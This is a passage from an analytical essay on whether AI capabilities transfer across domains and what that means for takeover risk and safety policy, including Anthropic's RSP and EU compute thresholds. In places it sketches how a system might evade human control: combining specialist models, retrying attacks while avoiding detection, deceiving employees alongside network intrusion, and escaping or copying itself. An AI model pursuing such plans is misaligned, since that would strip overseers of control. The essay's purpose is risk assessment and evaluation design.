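Recent results are also hard to reconcile with the all-or-nothing view. GPT-5.6 Sol proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture but did badly at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Someone who holds the view could reply that the proof combined existing ideas and was not true general reasoning. But if every achievement short of catastrophe counts as a combination of existing ideas, no one could safely test the view. Soares concedes that his own view has a similar problem, because people who doubt it now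 will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

His weaker claim, that broad abilities could arrive quickly, remains plausible. GPT-6 Astra did far better at the same games two months later. But such a sudden rise doesn't require a single underlying property, since small gains at each step add up on long tasks. It also isn't settled that alignment would fail to keep up. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people would supervise the AI.

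### The case for limits from specialisation

The world's best triathlete would easily lose a relay race against a team made up of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner, because training for three sports means compromising on each. If AI works the same way, the best system for each task will be a specialist, and a general system that tried to overpower humanity would face specialists in security, finance and military planning.

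Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues defend specialisation on similar grounds in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that a developer with limited resources has less for each task when it takes on more of them. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. Law, biology and programming share much structure, such as cause and effect, so the theorem does not show that being good at one must make a system worse at another.

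Understanding AI's 2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that knowledge, unlike computing power, can't be moved freely from one task to another. Knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Rocket companies and armed forces have knowledge that isn't in any public dataset, and they are unlikely to share it with a hostile AI. The essay therefore predicts many AI systems with different strengths, none able to take over.

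Developers look for errors that make a product less useful, so an AI system could also keep a weakness for years if it matters only for seizing power. This gives limited protection against a takeover, though, because seizing power requires many of the same skills as running a multinational company, including strategy, negotiation, computer security and managing large organisations. Customers will pay for all of these, so developers have a reason to fix weaknesses in them.

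In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether individual intelligence confers much power. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. The difference comes from accumulated knowledge, tools and cooperation. Even with the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society.

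Grace also notes that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. People will also have AI tools, so the relevant comparison is between an independent AI and people using similar technology.

This is a strong objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman mind could quickly take over. It is weaker against many copies working together, which could divide the work and share what they learned, much as a society does. Grace accepts that such a group could make great progress. She also makes an exception for problems where success depends on the best individual rather than on total effort. If no human can solve a particular math problem, the first AI to solve it has surpassed everyone. This has since happened with several famous conjectures.

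### The case for human and organisational limits

Even a very capable system has to work through people and institutions, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because systems that do well in development often do worse in practice. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's own validation but poorly in hospitals.

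Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their position for more capable models, this time with Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but say that human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society is transformed. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a faster way to run them.

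In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra objects that criminals don't wait for regulators. Replacing every job would take a long time because the most cautious employers would hold out, but a disaster requires only one early misuse. Many of the rules and preferences that slow helpful uses also don't apply to harmful ones.

Organisational limits therefore protect more against a rapid transformation of the whole economy than against an attack by a small group. Attackers still face physical obstacles, and in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices with AI help were no more likely to complete the virology workflow than novices without it. Narayanan would focus on such obstacles, for instance by screening orders for the materials used to make viruses. These measures work whether a model's biological skill comes from general ability or biology training.

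Cotra worries that companies could build a flexible, fast-learning system almost entirely through simulated environments and internal use, leaving the rest of the world unprepared for it. Narayanan thinks AI will have to learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations, which limits how fast it can advance. They agree that transfer is one of the main things that could show which of them is right, and Narayanan accepts that substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count strongly against his view.

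Narayanan doubts that change will be sudden, but he still recommends assuming that every model can escape and copy itself, because safety should not depend on those things being difficult. A safeguard that relies on models lacking an ability may fail all at once when a new model acquires it.

### An archipelago of experts

The arguments from specialisation tend to assume that a collection of narrow skills is less threatening than a general mind. Kilov rejects the distinction behind that assumption, in response to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell. They argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", as physicists do when they apply one law to both gravity and electricity. By their standard, a vast set of separate calculators would not be intelligent, however much it could do.

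Kilov replies that most human expertise would fail the same standard. If experts mainly rely on stores of specialised responses and still count as intelligent, so should a machine with millions of specialised modules. He calls such a machine an "archipelago of experts", in which one module might diagnose eye diseases, another manage supply chains and another read legal documents.

His conclusion is about what counts as intelligence, but it also matters for risk. If an attack steals money from a bank's customers, the loss is the same whether one general model or a dozen narrow ones carried it out. Evidence that no single model has every ability is therefore not evidence that no system combining several models does.

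Kilov uses a 1998 chess match to illustrate how a machine can supply a missing ability. Garry Kasparov had beaten his opponent 4–0 in ordinary chess a month earlier, but they drew 3–3 when both played with computers. The computers handled the calculation, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage by giving his opponent an ability that Kasparov had taken decades to develop.

An archipelago of specialist systems is weakest where the specialists have to work together. A person or program has to recognise which specialist a problem calls for, pass on the right information and notice when an answer is wrong. Recognising what is relevant can be hard even for people, as in the tumour experiment. A chess player with a computer has a single board and a clear question to ask about it. In a plan to evade human control, by contrast, what to say to an employee might depend on what an intrusion into the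 company's network had just revealed, and a delay or misunderstanding between specialists could ruin both the conversation and the intrusion.

### How much reassurance weak transfer provides

Developers and attackers can make up for weak transfer in several ways. One is to combine models. Suppose again that each of five abilities has a 50% chance of being present in any one model, but that an attacker can choose among four models for each. If their weaknesses are independent, the chance that at least one model has a given ability is

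1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94

and the chance of covering all five is 0.72, compared with 0.03 for a single model. If the work must pass between specialists four times and each handover succeeds 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.48. It would be lower still if the models had the same gaps, which is likely when developers use similar data.

Another way is to keep trying. A plan that works 3% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. Kilov cites research suggesting that human creativity depends heavily on making many attempts. Each work by a scientist or artist has a roughly constant chance of success, so those who produce more have more successes. An AI can produce attempts far faster than a person.

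Retrying is less useful when failure has consequences. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of alerting someone who stops the plan, the overall chance of success is only about 13%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. That favours attacks that can be rehearsed in private, such as writing an exploit for a copy of the target's software, over deceiving people or moving a public market. Retrying also doesn't help a system that completely lacks a required ability, since it will fail every time.

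A developer can also train the model on the missing skill, as Yang and colleagues did with logic problems. Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging AI by how quickly it can learn new tasks rather than by what it can already do. This measure would also be useful for safety. If a model fails a test of a dangerous capability but could pass after a few days of cheap training, the failure offers little protection once people can download the model and train it themselves.

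Some abilities are harder to train, because nobody can easily grade thousands of attempts to deceive a police force or run a secret organisation. Even so, there may be substitutes for them. For example, a system that was bad at persuasion might pay people instead. The abilities most worth testing are therefore those that a plan requires and that an attacker can't readily buy, replace or train.

Weak transfer is most reassuring when a model acts alone, gets no further training, and attracts attention when it fails. It is much less reassuring when a well-funded group has several models and time to practise. Loss of control could come to resemble the second case if a system had access to its developer's computers and could train other models.

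### AI research as a route to other abilities

Automated AI research requires a narrower range of capabilities than a takeover, but it could later lead to systems with the wider range. A system that was good only at improving AI could help build a successor trained in biology and persuasion, without having to transfer its own skill to either.

How quickly this happened would depend on why abilities improve together. If one underlying ability drives them all, a better training method could improve every domain at once. If abilities are separate, automated researchers would have to collect data and design tasks for each domain. They could do that quickly for programming, but training a model to do laboratory work might require real experiments, which are limited by how fast cells grow.

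One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers research in any field where fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now the company tests only AI research, which it says probably suits current systems and is easier to assess than other fields. It also warns that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats in the policy very quickly.

A model would reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation, so that two years of progress fit into one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, a normal year's progress is ninefold, and a year at the doubled rate would bring 81-fold progress (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive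 would not necessarily double the rate, since they may also have to wait for computers.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold then in force. AI agents' weakness at choosing experiments and interpreting results may still be holding research back.

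On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing general release does not by itself prevent a company from using a model for its own research, where this threat would begin.

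Using AI research as a proxy for all research is itself a cross-domain prediction that a model which can't automate AI research, the field that suits it best, won't automate energy or weapons research either. This is reasonable for a general model from a company that concentrates on programming. It would be wrong for a specialised system such as AlphaFold, which transformed protein structure prediction but could not do AI research.

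### What safety rules infer

Companies and governments can't test every model for every danger, so their rules use general evidence to decide when testing is necessary. This evidence is usually the computing power used in training, scores on broad tests, or similarity to a model that has already been assessed.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 required a preliminary assessment of a model, then a full assessment only if the model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. "Notably more capable" meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements after the original training.

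The current policy relies more on written arguments about risk. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. Its measure of progress in AI research uses "aggregate capabilities", so the average could hide a sharp rise in one dangerous skill. For example, if the rate of progress quadrupled in one of ten equally weighted domains and stayed the same in the rest, the average rate would rise by only 30%.

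Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the company's experience with previous models as part of its argument that the latest models are not secretly and severely misaligned. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is when such experience would be least useful.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes companies' policy frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The EU act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model and reduce any risks to society at large. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, based on factors that include its benchmark results.

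The compute threshold is a sensible reason to look more closely, because models trained with more computing power tend to be better at many things. It is less informative about models below it, since a small model trained on biological data could be dangerous in biology and unremarkable elsewhere. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for this with a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

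The EU's voluntary code of practice also uses similarity, relaxing some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on benchmarks relevant to the risk. This comparison is a better basis for reducing tests than a low score in some other field, unless both models score near the maximum.

### Why a low score elsewhere is not enough

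Suppose that half of all new models have a dangerous ability and that its correlation with a general score is 0.5. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a model in the top half on the general score has a 67% chance of having the ability, and one in the bottom half has a 33% chance. High and low scores are equally informative here, since each moves the estimate by 17 percentage points.

A high score can justify testing a model for a dangerous ability without proving that the model has it, because skipping a needed test can cost far more than running an unnecessary one. If a test costs $1 million and would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm whenever the ability is present, testing is worthwhile if the chance of finding the ability exceeds 0.1%. At a 33% chance, the expected benefit is $330 million, or 330 times the cost of the test.

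A model can also score low in other domains for reasons unrelated to the dangerous ability. For example, the developer may have trained it on the dangerous field and neglected the one that evaluators tested. Tests in other domains can therefore miss a strength in the dangerous field as well as a weakness.

Evaluators can reasonably skip some tests. A model that can't write a coherent paragraph won't run a complex fraud, because the fraud requires coherent writing. A low writing score therefore rules out every version of the plan in which the model does the work. To justify skipping a test, evaluators need to show that the missing ability is necessary and that nobody could easily supply it. The precursor tests for scheming failed partly because their hardest versions required insights that scheming itself did not.

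GPT-6.2 Astra's results in security and mathematics are reason enough for the regulator to pay for trials in a simulated market. Poor results in virology would not have been a reason to cancel them.
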